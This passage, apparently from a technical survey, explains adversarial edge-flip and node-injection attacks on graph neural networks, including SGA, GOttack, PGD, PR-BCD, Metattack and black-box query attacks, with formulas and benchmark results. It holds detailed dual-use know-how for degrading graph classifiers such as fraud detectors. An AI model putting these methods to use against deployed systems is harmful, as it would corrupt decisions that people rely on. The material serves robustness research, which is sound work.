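SGA also divides the surrogate's raw scores by five before applying softmax. Li and colleagues found that the surrogate often gave the correct class a probability near one and all others a probability near zero, which made the gradients vanish. Their loss is the difference between the log-probabilities of the second-ranked class and the correct class. In exact arithmetic, dividing the scores by five only divides this loss by five and leaves the order of the flips unchanged, so the benefit for this loss must come from keeping the computer from rounding probabilities to zero or one.

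They attacked 1,000 random test nodes per graph, with a budget equal to the target's degree, and retrained the victim models afterwards. For comparison, they ran Nettack, limited to edge changes, and a version of GradArgmax, the gradient attack from Dai and colleagues, that could both insert and delete edges. The Reddit graph has 232,965 posts and 11.7 million edges. The times are for one direct attack and exclude training the surrogate.

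| | Cora | PubMed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, Nettack | 1.15 s | 39.5 s | failed |
| Time, SGA | 0.011 s | 0.020 s | 12.2 s |
| GCN accuracy on targets, no attack | 83.5% | 86.5% | 93.6% |
| After GradArgmax | 32.6% | 15.8% | failed |
| After Nettack | 2.4% | 3.4% | failed |
| After SGA | 2.1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |

In direct attacks on PubMed, SGA was almost 2,000 times as fast as Nettack and lowered the GCN's accuracy slightly more. In influencer attacks, SGA was over 5,700 times as fast as Nettack, but both methods were far less effective than in direct attacks. The GCN still classified 70.7% of the targets correctly after SGA and 72.0% after Nettack.

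The gap between SGA and GradArgmax suggests that a gradient attack can work well if the attacker uses the gradient carefully. Both used the same trained surrogate, but GradArgmax computes the gradient once and chooses all its flips from that ranking, while SGA recomputes the gradient after every flip. Li and colleagues attribute SGA's advantage to its loss, its rescaled scores and its focus on a small subgraph, but their comparison does not separate the effects of these from the effect of recomputing the gradient.

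The attack's success also depended on the victim model's architecture. GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from the combined features of its neighbours, still classified 25.8% of the Cora targets correctly after the direct SGA attack. Li and colleagues suggest that this separation helps because an edge attack leaves the target's own features intact.

### Choosing nodes by structural role

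*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search using the shape of the graph around each possible new neighbour. It counts how often a node appears in each position of small connected patterns of up to five nodes, called graphlets. Positions that can be swapped without changing the graphlet, such as the two ends of a chain, count as one. This gives 73 distinct positions, called orbits, across the 30 graphlets, so each node gets a list of 73 counts.

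GOttack considers only nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18. Orbit 15 is either end of a five-node chain. Orbit 18 is an endpoint of a branched five-node pattern, three edges away from another endpoint. The attacker counts orbits once for the whole graph and can reuse the counts for every target. GOttack then scores each flip involving these nodes with Nettack's surrogate loss and makes the best one.

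Alom and colleagues report that several well-known gradient-based attacks often pick nodes of this type, although they aren't designed to. They suggest this happens because these nodes are on the periphery of the graph, far from most targets, and distant nodes in a homophilous graph tend to have different labels. They support this with a theorem that a random walk from any target takes longer to reach nodes in these orbits than other nodes.

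Low degree may be another reason. A node that appears mostly at the ends of chains probably has few links, which already makes it a more harmful false neighbour in a GCN. If low degree explains most of the effect, filtering by degree might work nearly as well as counting orbits.

Alom and colleagues report that GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks and took about 55% as long as the fastest competing method. Its higher misclassification rate may depend on the set-up. In the 2026 benchmark from Ngo and colleagues, FGA, Nettack, SGA and GOttack came within about four percentage points of each other when each flipped one edge per target against a GCN on Cora.

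### Do explanation methods find better places to attack?

Chanda and colleagues also narrow the search in their global attack, by confining random edge insertions and deletions to nodes that GNNExplainer marks as important. Before changing any edges, the attacker applies GNNExplainer to each node and, in the best-performing runs, keeps the top two edges for each. Every node on one of these edges counts as important.

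Chanda and colleagues claim that attacking this subset does more damage than attacking the entire graph. To test this, they skipped the explanation step and made the same kinds of random changes among all nodes in Cora. The misclassification rate was higher with the explanation step at every ratio of insertions to deletions they tried, from one to seven.

This result supports the narrower claim that random changes do more damage among the selected nodes than among all nodes. The control picked flips at random, whereas a search of the whole graph would compare possible flips and pick the most harmful, as FGA and Nettack do. The two attacks may also have made different numbers of flips, because matching the ratio of insertions to deletions does not fix the total. The selected part of the graph may not be small either, because two edges for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes could add up to 5,416 of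 the 10,556 directed edges.

The explanation method made a large difference. The GCN misclassified 27.1% of test nodes in Cora with PGExplainer, which trains a neural network to produce the explanations, and 35.5% with GNNExplainer. Both methods rate only existing edges, so neither can show which missing edge would do the most harm if added.

Chanda and colleagues also compared their attack with two that do optimise over the graph. On Cora, they report a misclassification rate of 33.1% for their own attack, after adjusting for different starting accuracies. From the original papers, they cite 31.0% for an attack that relaxes edges to continuous values and 32.7% for Metattack. These gaps are small and the conditions differed, so the comparison does not show that an explanation-based attack works better than an optimised search of the whole graph. The Metattack figure comes from poisoning a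 DeepWalk model without access to its weights, while their own attack had full access to a trained GCN. Their 5% limit also applied only to the net change in the number of edges, whereas the other two attacks could change at most 5% of the edges.

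## How does an attacker lower accuracy across the whole graph?

In a global attack, the attacker has one budget of edge flips to divide among all the test nodes, and can add or remove the edge between any two nodes in the graph. The attacker therefore needs a way to search far more flips than in a direct attack on one node. The attack also needs a loss that favors nodes whose predicted labels can be changed with few flips. The search is simpler in evasion attacks, where the victim model's weights stay fixed.

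### Projected gradient descent

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), an optimisation method already common in attacks on image classifiers. They give each pair of nodes a number sᵢⱼ between 0 (no flip) and 1 (a full flip). The altered graph is

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + (1 − 2Aᵢⱼ) sᵢⱼ,

so a value of 0.3 creates a missing edge with strength 0.3, or weakens an existing edge to 0.7. The loss now changes smoothly with s. The attacker repeats two steps:

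1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every sᵢⱼ and move all the values a little in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Project the values back onto the budget. Cut them off at 0 and 1, and if they still add up to more than Δ, first subtract the same number μ from all of them, chosen so that the total after cutting off is exactly Δ.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds in their experiments. The attacker then treats each sᵢⱼ as the probability of flipping that pair, draws 20 random graphs and keeps the most harmful one within the budget.

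For example, suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step leaves three candidates at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. These add up to 1.8, so the projection subtracts 0.3 from each and sets the negative result to 0, which leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A random draw then makes exactly one flip with probability 0.52, no flips with probability 0.24 and two flips with probability 0.24. The attacker discards any draw with two flips.

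A greedy attack such as FGA chooses one flip at a time and keeps it, whereas PGD can lower the value it gave a flip early on if other flips turn out to work better. However, the attacker optimises a graph with fractional edges, and the discrete graph they sample from it may do less damage. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* names this relaxation gap and poor scalability as PGD's main drawbacks.

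With a budget of 5% of the edges, PGD raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, and on Citeseer from 28.9% to 36.0%. A greedy gradient attack reached 25.2% and 34.6%. Xu and colleagues also ran DICE, a simple baseline that deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between them. DICE reached only 18.9% on Cora and 29.8% on Citeseer, so an attack's success depends heavily on which links between classes the attacker adds.

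### Searching a random block of edges

PGD stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed for such an attack on PubMed at around 20 GB. The paper also compares the size of a full adjacency matrix with that of a sparse one, which lists only the existing edges.

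| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Sparse matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) avoids the full matrix by working on a random block of b node pairs at a time. It takes a PGD step on those pairs and projects them onto the budget, which sets many of their values to zero. The attacker keeps the pairs with positive values, replaces the rest with new random pairs and repeats. If more than half the block has positive values, the attacker drops the lowest ones until half the block is free. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the remaining values and draws a discrete graph as in PGD.

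The extra memory depends on b instead of n². The block must be larger than the budget, but the budget is usually a small fraction of the existing edges. The lower memory use let Geisler and colleagues attack ogbn-arxiv on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, less than a tenth of what the full matrix alone would need. Training a GCN and attacking it, for 500 rounds each, took less than two minutes. For Products they used a 32 GB card, mainly because training the three-layer GCN already took about 30 GB.

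They also estimate that a traditional attack on a graph of 111 million papers would need about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of memory, compared with 11 GB for theirs. On that graph, however, they ran only attacks on single nodes, against a GNN designed for very large graphs.

On a large graph, most pairs never enter the block. With a block of one million pairs, for example, 500 rounds could cover at most 3.5% of the 14.3 billion pairs in ogbn-arxiv. The attack can still work if many different sets of flips do similar damage, and the experiments suggest that they do. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10%, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and PGD lowered it to 66.2%. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although a longer search partly made up for a small block. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that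 ignores the edges.

### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

Most early global attacks maximised the average cross-entropy over the nodes. Cross-entropy keeps rising after a node has been misclassified, so an attacker can raise the loss without lowering accuracy. Consider two nodes in a two-class problem:

- The model gives the first node's correct class a probability of 0.05, so it already mislabels the node. Pushing the probability down to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy by 1.61 and changes no label.
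- The model gives the second node's correct class a probability of 0.55. Pushing it down to 0.45 raises the cross-entropy by only 0.20, but the model now mislabels the node.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may flip an edge that raises the loss on a node the model already misclassifies, rather than one that would cause a new misclassification. Geisler and colleagues observed this on PubMed, where much of the 1% budget for attacking a one-layer GCN went to nodes that were already misclassified. In some runs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level while the loss kept rising.

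Another common choice is the Carlini–Wagner loss, named after the researchers who introduced it for images. For a node with correct class y and raw scores z, it is

min( max z_c − z_y, 0 ), the maximum running over all classes c other than y.

The clipped margin loss stops rising once a node is misclassified, but below that point its slope is constant. A node near the decision boundary therefore gets no more weight than one classified with high confidence, and the attacker may use edge flips on confident nodes without changing any of their labels.

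To lower accuracy as far as possible, the attacker should start with the nodes whose predicted labels take the fewest edge flips to change. Geisler and colleagues proved that this is optimal if attacks on different nodes do not interact and the number of flips a node requires depends only on its margin. They first tried masked cross-entropy, which averages the loss over correctly classified nodes only. In a greedy attack on PubMed, it lowered accuracy about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy, but it hardly helped PGD. Once PGD has changed a node's label, the flips responsible get no more gradient from the masked loss, while the projection keeps subtracting μ from their values. The flips weaken until the node returns to its correct class, and the process starts again.

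The tanh-margin loss avoids this:

tanh( max z_c − z_y ).

The slope of the tanh margin loss is 1 at the decision boundary, 0.42 when the two class scores differ by 1, and 0.01 when they differ by 3. Nodes near the boundary therefore have the most influence on the gradient, and confidently misclassified nodes have almost none. The slope is still positive just past the boundary, so PGD keeps attacking a node until it is misclassified by a clear margin.

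Geisler and colleagues found that the choice of loss mattered most with tiny budgets and less with large ones, especially on undirected graphs. This may be why Xu and colleagues saw little difference between cross-entropy (28.0% misclassification) and a Carlini–Wagner loss (27.8%) with a 5% budget on Cora. A suitable loss also narrows the gap between PGD and simpler searches. In the Cora-ML test, a greedy attack with masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 64.1%, slightly below the result for PGD with the tanh margin.

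### Spending the budget on vulnerable nodes

The slope of the tanh margin directs the attack towards vulnerable nodes. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023), Zhu, Chen and colleagues instead select these nodes before the attack starts. They first used SGA to attack nodes one at a time and found that most were misclassified after only a few false edges. They then tested which node properties best predicted whose labels a global attack had flipped. Classification margin and degree were the best predictors in most cases, ahead of PageRank, clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality.

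The partial graph attack (PGA) uses a surrogate GCN to choose its targets. The attacker doesn't have the test labels, so he measures each node's margin, the gap between the surrogate's two highest scores. He drops nodes with a very small margin, which the model may already mislabel, then those with a large margin or a high degree. He shortlists edge insertions much as SGA does, by the surrogate's second-ranked class and the size of the gradient. He then flips edges greedily, using a loss that combines the tanh margin with masked cross-entropy. To save time on large graphs, he can make several flips per gradient calculation.

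The table shows a GCN's accuracy after attacks with a budget of 5%. GR-BCD, the greedy variant of PR-BCD, flips the node pairs with the largest gradients in each random block.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 71.5% | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| PGD, tanh margin | 72.3% | 65.6% | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| PR-BCD | 70.3% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 41.1% |
| GR-BCD | 68.9% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 29.6% |
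| PGA | 66.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 30.0% |

PGA's advantage comes partly from its choice of targets. When Zhu and colleagues replaced those targets on Cora with random ones, accuracy fell only to 70.0%, about the same as with PR-BCD. With robust targets, it fell only to 75.5%. In a separate test of the 276 nodes PGA selected on Cora, one false neighbour was enough to change the predicted label of 229 nodes, and the other 47 needed two.

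The attackers in this comparison had no access to the victim's weights and used surrogate models instead. PR-BCD can also use the victim's own gradients, so the table does not show which method is stronger with full access. PGA's lead was much smaller against some victims with built-in defences. On Cora, for example, GNNGuard, which gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours, had an accuracy of 76.1% under both PGA and PR-BCD.

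In the same experiments, the tanh margin was not always the more effective loss. With PGD on Cora, it lowered the GCN's accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 75.8% for the Carlini–Wagner loss. On PubMed, the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered accuracy to 54.6%, compared with 68.9% for the tanh margin. Step size and other settings can strongly affect PGD, so the loss may not be the only cause of these differences.

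### Poisoning through the training process

In a poisoning attack, changing an edge can affect distant nodes because it also changes the weights the model learns. For example, a toy model could average the values of each node and its neighbours, multiply that mean by a single weight w, and use the sign of the result as the node's label. If the only labelled node has the value +1, a positive label and no neighbours, its mean is 1. Training therefore makes w positive, and the model correctly labels other nodes with positive means.

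If an attacker links the labelled node to two −1 nodes, its mean becomes (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. The model can now fit the positive label only with a negative w. After training, it mislabels every node with a positive mean, even in parts of the graph the attacker has not changed. A gradient computed with fixed weights would not capture this effect, because the new edges do not influence distant nodes when the weights are fixed.

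Metattack, the global poisoning attack from Zügner and Günnemann, captures it by treating the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter, a setting that stays fixed while the weights are trained. Let ℓ be the training loss, L the attacker's loss and α the size of a training step. Ordinary gradient descent updates the weights by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∂ℓ/∂θₜ.

After T steps, the attacker's loss depends on A directly, through message passing, and indirectly, through the trained weights. By the chain rule, its total derivative is

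dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA).

This is the meta-gradient. To find dθ_T/dA, differentiate the training update itself:

dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α · ( ∂²ℓ/∂θₜ∂A + (∂²ℓ/∂θₜ²) · dθₜ/dA ).

The initial weights do not depend on the graph, so dθ₀/dA = 0, and the formula gives each later derivative from the one before it. The first term in the bracket is the edge's effect on the current training step, and the second carries forward its effect on earlier steps. In practice, software applies the same chain rule backwards through the stored training steps, which is called unrolling.

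Metattack uses the same linear two-layer surrogate as Nettack but keeps the softmax. For each flip, the attacker trains the surrogate from new random weights, for 100 steps in the main experiments, and computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes. The attacker reverses the sign for pairs that already have an edge, because flipping those pairs removes the edge, and then makes the permitted flip with the highest value. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget means 399 flips, each with its own training run. Memory still grows with n², and Zügner and Günnemann put the limit on an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes.

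### Replacing the missing labels

The attacker wants to raise the error on test nodes but does not have their labels. One option is to maximise the loss on the labelled nodes, since a model that fits its training data badly will probably do badly elsewhere. The other option, self-training, is to train the surrogate on the clean graph, use it to predict the missing labels, and then maximise the loss on the unlabelled nodes as if those predictions were correct. The victim never trains on the predicted labels.

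Predicted labels were a good substitute for the true test labels. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack with each at a 5% budget. On Cora-ML, a GCN's misclassification rate was 24.5% with predicted labels (self-training) and 21.0% with true labels. On Citeseer, the rates were 34.6% and 34.2%. True labels gave a stronger attack on Polblogs, where the rate was 25.6%, compared with 22.5% for predicted labels.

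### Metattack's original results

In these 2019 experiments, 10% of the nodes had labels, and the attacker had to keep the degree distribution almost unchanged and leave every node with at least one edge. The table shows a GCN's misclassification rate after retraining on graphs with 5% of the edges changed.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
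| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient with fixed weights | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack, training loss | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Metattack, self-training | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

On Citeseer, the attacked GCN did worse than a logistic regression that used only the papers' words. With a 1% budget, self-training raised the misclassification rate on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.0%, but with a 10% budget the rate reached 34.5%. The attack also lowered DeepWalk's accuracy on some graphs. On Polblogs, which has two classes, changing 5% of the edges made DeepWalk misclassify 59.0% of the blogs.

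Metattack lowered accuracy mainly by causing the model to learn bad weights. Zügner and Günnemann showed this by changing 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, training weights on the clean and poisoned graphs, and testing each set of weights on both. Weights trained on the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate on the clean graph.

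### Cheaper meta-gradients and Meta-PGD

The full meta-gradient requires second derivatives and the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann tested an approximation that computes ordinary gradients at each step, treats the weights as constants and adds the results together:

dL/dA ≈ Σₜ [ λ · ∂ℓ/∂A + (1 − λ) · ∂L/∂A ], evaluated at θₜ.

L is the self-training loss, and λ sets the balance between labelled and unlabelled nodes. The approximation saves memory because the attacker can discard each set of weights after use. With 5% of edges perturbed on Cora-ML, setting λ = 1 raised misclassification to 21.8%, close to the 22.0% from the full meta-gradient of the training loss. Setting λ = 0.5 raised it to 20.7% on Cora-ML but had almost no effect on Citeseer.

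*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* introduced Meta-PGD, which replaces Metattack's greedy choices with PGD, as part of a method for attacking defended models. The attacker gives each pair of nodes a value between 0 and 1, trains the surrogate on the resulting graph and unrolls the training to get the meta-gradient. The attacker then updates all the values at once, projects them onto the budget and repeats the process before sampling a discrete graph. Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack, and starting from another attack's flips sometimes improved it further. However, a single run of the greedy method also gives an attack for every smaller budget, since the attacker can stop after any flip.

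An attacker can also skip the meta-gradient, run an evasion attack and let the victim train on the altered graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that unrolling the training almost always worked better. Even so, evasion attacks can remain effective after retraining. In Zhu and colleagues' PGA experiments, a GCN retrained on the attacked Cora graph had an accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 66.3% when its weights stayed fixed. That comparison did not include Metattack or Meta-PGD, so it does not show how much further a meta-gradient would have lowered accuracy. The fixed-weight gradient barely worked in the Metattack experiments, which suggests that the quality of the evasion attack matters too.

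### Why Metattack's flips cluster near labelled nodes

About 80% of Metattack's edge flips on Cora-ML were insertions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. DICE makes the same kinds of changes using the true labels but does much less damage, so class alone cannot explain the attack's strength. Zügner and Günnemann also compared degrees, path lengths and edge centrality, and found only slight differences between inserted and original edges.

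Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, measured where Metattack's flips on Cora fell in relation to the labelled nodes. They divided the number of flips in each region by the number of edges originally there. When the attacker's overall budget reached 20% of the edges, this rate exceeded 100% among pairs of labelled nodes. At a budget of 25%, it also exceeded 100% for mixed pairs, which have one labelled and one unlabelled node. If the labelled nodes are a random tenth of the graph, about 18% of the edges are mixed, so mixed pairs would account for over 70% of all the flips at the 25% budget.

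One possible explanation is that a two-layer GCN's training loss depends only on the graph within two steps of a labelled node, so changing an edge affects the learned weights only if it alters one of those neighbourhoods. Changing edges at the labelled nodes themselves does this most directly.

To test whether the location of the flips mattered, Zhan and Pei ran DICE in two ways. One version chose flips across the whole graph, and the other made 10% of them between labelled nodes and 90% between labelled and unlabelled nodes. At a budget of 50%, the misclassification rate was 56% higher in the second version. Location made little difference at low budgets, so it does not explain why Metattack beats DICE at 5%.

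Clustering also makes the attack depend on which nodes have labels. Zhan and Pei used 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for validation, then swapped the two sets after the attack. The swap raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.6% to 81.2% with a 10% attack budget, and from 55.9% to 80.5% with a 20% budget. They tested this only on Cora, and the attacker had designed the attack for the original training set. An attacker who expected the swap could compute the meta-gradient for both sets, or for many random training sets.

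## What can an attacker do without seeing inside the model?

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights may still be able to change the input graph and observe the model's output for each node. This output is either a score for every class or only a label.

### What each interface gives the attacker

The attacker changes edges through the input interface, and can often read the graph there too. If he can see the whole graph, he can look for low-degree nodes that differ from the target, which make the most harmful false neighbours in a GCN. But he may see much less. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) assumes only that he knows the target's own links, as someone who controls a social media account would.

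An attacker can use the model's output to judge whether an edge flip helped. Suppose a flip lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises that of the runner-up from 0.35 to 0.40. An attacker who receives these scores can tell that the margin has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.05, so he keeps the flip. An attacker who receives only labels gets the same label as before and learns almost nothing.

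Researchers do not agree on the names for these levels of access. Dai and colleagues use "restricted black-box" for an attacker who can query the model on some nodes but not on the target nodes. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) uses the same term for an attacker who has the graph and the features but no labels or predictions.

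### A surrogate trained on the same data

An attacker who has the training labels can train a surrogate model and use it to choose which edges to flip, as Nettack and Metattack do, without needing the victim model's outputs.

Jin and colleagues point out that labels can be the hardest data for an attacker to get. A fraudster may know who is connected to whom on a social network without knowing which users a lender has marked as bad risks. He also cannot check whether his edge flips work on the victim model unless he can query it.

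### Score queries

An attacker who receives scores can search by trial and error. The simplest approach would test each candidate edge separately to estimate the gradient, but according to Wang and colleagues, this takes two queries per node in every round, or 5,416 for Cora. Their attack makes one query per round and treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks an option and learns only that option's reward.

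The attacker may change only the target's own edges, up to B of them, and each change also has a cost. He gives every other node a value in a vector s, starting at zero, where a high value means that he should flip its link to the target. The loss L is the target's classification margin, cut off at a chosen negative value, and he tries to lower it. In each round he does the following:

1. Draw a random direction u of length one and compute s + δu, where δ is a small number.
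2. Flip the links with the B largest values, query the model and calculate L from the scores.
3. Estimate the gradient as g = (n/δ) · L · u, where n is the number of nodes.
4. Replace s with s − ηg, where η is the step size, and project the result back onto the budget.

A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many directions approximates the gradient. With one candidate edge, for example, u is either +1 or −1, and the average of the two estimates is [L(s + δ) − L(s − δ)]/(2δ), the usual approximation of a slope.

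The derivation assumes that the attacker can query fractional edges, but step 2 requires rounding them. With the published settings on Cora, a margin of 0.5 also shifts a typical entry of s by about 2,600, and the projection then confines every entry to between 0 and 0.3, so the latest random direction outweighs nearly everything learned from earlier queries. If Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm exactly as written, it may have worked more like repeated random guessing than gradient descent.

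They also prove a bound on the attacker's regret, the total gap between the losses he gets over T queries and the loss he would get by using the best set of flips every time:

Regret(T) ≤ C · √n · T^(3/4), for some constant C.

Dividing this by T gives an average gap of at most C · √n / T^(1/4), a bound that shrinks as the attacker makes more queries. But the bound does not give the number of queries needed to change a label, and the proof assumes a convex loss, while a GNN's loss is usually not convex. The bound is also very loose when the attacker makes few queries. If C were 1, the bound for Cora after 50 queries would be about 19.6, but margins range from −1 to 1, so the gap can never exceed 2. The bound would fall below 2 only after about 460,000 queries.

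The experiments are better evidence that the attack works. Wang and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified nodes in each of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, usually with 50 queries and up to five flips per target. They report success rates above 80%, and in some cases above 90%, against GCN and SGC. The next-best method, Dai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack adapted to use scores, reached at most 80% and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for a similar success rate.

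### Label-only queries

Dai and colleagues designed that attack, RL-S2V, to work even when the model returns only labels. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and learns which ones lead to a reward. Here each action is an edge flip, and each sequence starts with a target node and the clean graph. After a fixed number of flips, the program queries the victim model and receives its only reward, which is +1 if the target is misclassified and −1 if it is not.

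The program learns a function Q that estimates the final reward from the current graph and the next action. Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so it chooses an edge in two steps, first one end and then the other:

Q₁(graph, u) = max Q₂(graph, u, v), the maximum running over all nodes v.

Q₁ is the value of picking node u first, assuming the best partner follows. Q₂ is the value of completing the flip between u and v. For the last flip, Q₂ equals the final reward, and for earlier flips it equals the best Q₁ on the altered graph. On Cora, choosing the nodes one at a time requires 5,416 node scores per flip instead of scores for about 7.3 million ordered pairs. Both functions are GNNs, so they can score nodes in neighbourhoods where the program has never made a query.

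To test this, Dai and colleagues trained RL-S2V on one set of nodes and applied it to a second set without querying the victim model about them. For each target, the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of it. The Finance graph contains about 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the task is to detect abnormal transactions. The table shows a GCN's accuracy and includes an exhaustive search of all permitted deletions, which is the best possible attack.

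| Attack | Cora, queried | Cora, not queried | Finance, queried | Finance, not queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Random deletion | 78.5% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 90.8% |
| RL-S2V | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 89.1% |
| Exhaustive search | 70.7% | 70.8% | 85.2% | 88.9% |

On Cora, RL-S2V achieved 95% of the largest possible drop in accuracy for nodes it had queried and 55% for nodes it had not. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to new targets, even though each node has different neighbours. On Finance, it achieved about 93% of the possible drop for nodes it had not queried.

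The test was easy because one deletion per target leaves no sequence to learn, and a typical paper in Cora has few enough edges nearby for an attacker to try them all. That ease may also explain why scores gave no advantage. Dai and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm that uses scores to keep the most damaging of 100 altered graphs, then combines and mutates them over ten rounds. It lowered accuracy on the queried Cora nodes to 71.2%, the same as RL-S2V with labels alone. Neither result shows how well a label-only attacker can choose insertions from thousands of possible links.

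Wang and colleagues left label-only attacks to future work. In *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (2023), Zhou, Dong and colleagues adapted an existing label-only edge attack to inject nodes, but tested it on classifying whole graphs. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that ReWatt, a later method that learns to rewire edges, outperformed RL-S2V. It also reports that other researchers turned to node injection because they considered it more realistic.

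### Recent query attacks that inject nodes

Two attacks from 2026 use the model's output interface without changing existing edges. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) queries the model once for a matrix Z of all nodes' output representations. It computes the main eigenvector of ZZᵀ, which has one entry per node, and uses those entries to set the strength of the links between the injected nodes and the real ones. Kohli and Sikdar proved that a version that also uses the model's weights changes the outputs of a two-layer SGC as much as possible under a limit on total link strength. But a large change in the outputs does not always change a label, and the attacker cannot choose which nodes are affected most.

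Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, use reinforcement learning with score queries. They injected one node per target. The one edge in the budget always joined this node to the target, so the program chose only the node's features. They report misclassification rates of up to almost 94% on PubMed. This shows how much damage one well-designed false neighbour can do, but an attacker limited to edge flips would have to find such a node already in the graph.

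### No outputs at all

An operator can hide every prediction and still leave the attacker able to read and change the graph. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, built GF-Attack for this case. The attacker does not know a GCN's weights, but he can compute how the edges combine the features, which Chang and colleagues call the graph filter. For an SGC with K layers, they write it as

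H = (P + I)^K, where P = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2).

D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and I is the identity matrix. They use the same filter for GCN, because the two models filter features in a similar way. The attack has four steps:

1. Split P into its eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values over the nodes, and the filter multiplies it by (λᵢ + 1)^K.
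2. Keep the first T patterns as a summary of the graph. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that a few patterns can describe a model's output representations well.
3. For each possible flip, estimate how badly this summary would fit the filtered features. The score is an upper bound on the error, Σ(λ′ᵢ + 1)^(2K) · Σ‖uᵢᵀX‖², where both sums run over the patterns after the first T and λ′ᵢ is the eigenvalue after the flip.
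4. Make the flips with the highest scores.

With K = 2, a leftover pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 adds 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 to the first sum, while one with an eigenvalue of −0.5 adds 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. The attacker therefore gains most by strengthening the leftover patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

Splitting the matrix again for every flip would take too long, so GF-Attack estimates the new eigenvalues. For an insertion between nodes a and b, the standard first-order estimate is

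λ′ ≈ λ + 2xₐx_b − λ(xₐ² + x_b²),

where x solves Ax = λDx and has been scaled so that xᵀDx = 1. For a deletion, the change has the opposite sign. If a and b have the same value in a pattern, linking them strengthens it. If an attacker also keeps the old eigenvectors to save time, the second sum in the score is the same for every flip, so the features no longer affect the ranking.

Chang and colleagues report that flipping even one edge consistently harmed GCN, SGC, DeepWalk and LINE, a method similar to DeepWalk. The original attack assumed the attacker knew the number of layers, but in the 2021 version they proved it can work without this knowledge. However, the score doesn't use labels, so the attack can choose a flip that distorts the representations without changing any node's predicted class.

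In Zhan and Pei's attack, the attacker replaces the missing labels by grouping the nodes with spectral clustering, treating each cluster as a class, and training a surrogate model on these invented labels. The attacker then divides the nodes into five parts, computes a meta-gradient with each part as the training set, and adds the results. After discarding the half of the node pairs whose gradients vary most between parts, the attacker makes the best remaining flip, which adds or removes an edge. This spreads the flips across the graph instead of concentrating them around one training set.

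With a budget of 20% of the edges in Cora, the label-free attack caused a GCN to misclassify 23.9% of test nodes, compared with 21.3% for random insertions. The gap was larger on Cora-ML, where the rates at a 40% budget were 45.1% and 30.8%. In the same paper, Metattack with the real training labels caused 44.1% misclassification on Cora at the 20% budget. Some of this difference comes from the label-free attack's rule against joining very dissimilar nodes, but the training labels probably account for much of it.

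### Finding influential nodes from the graph alone

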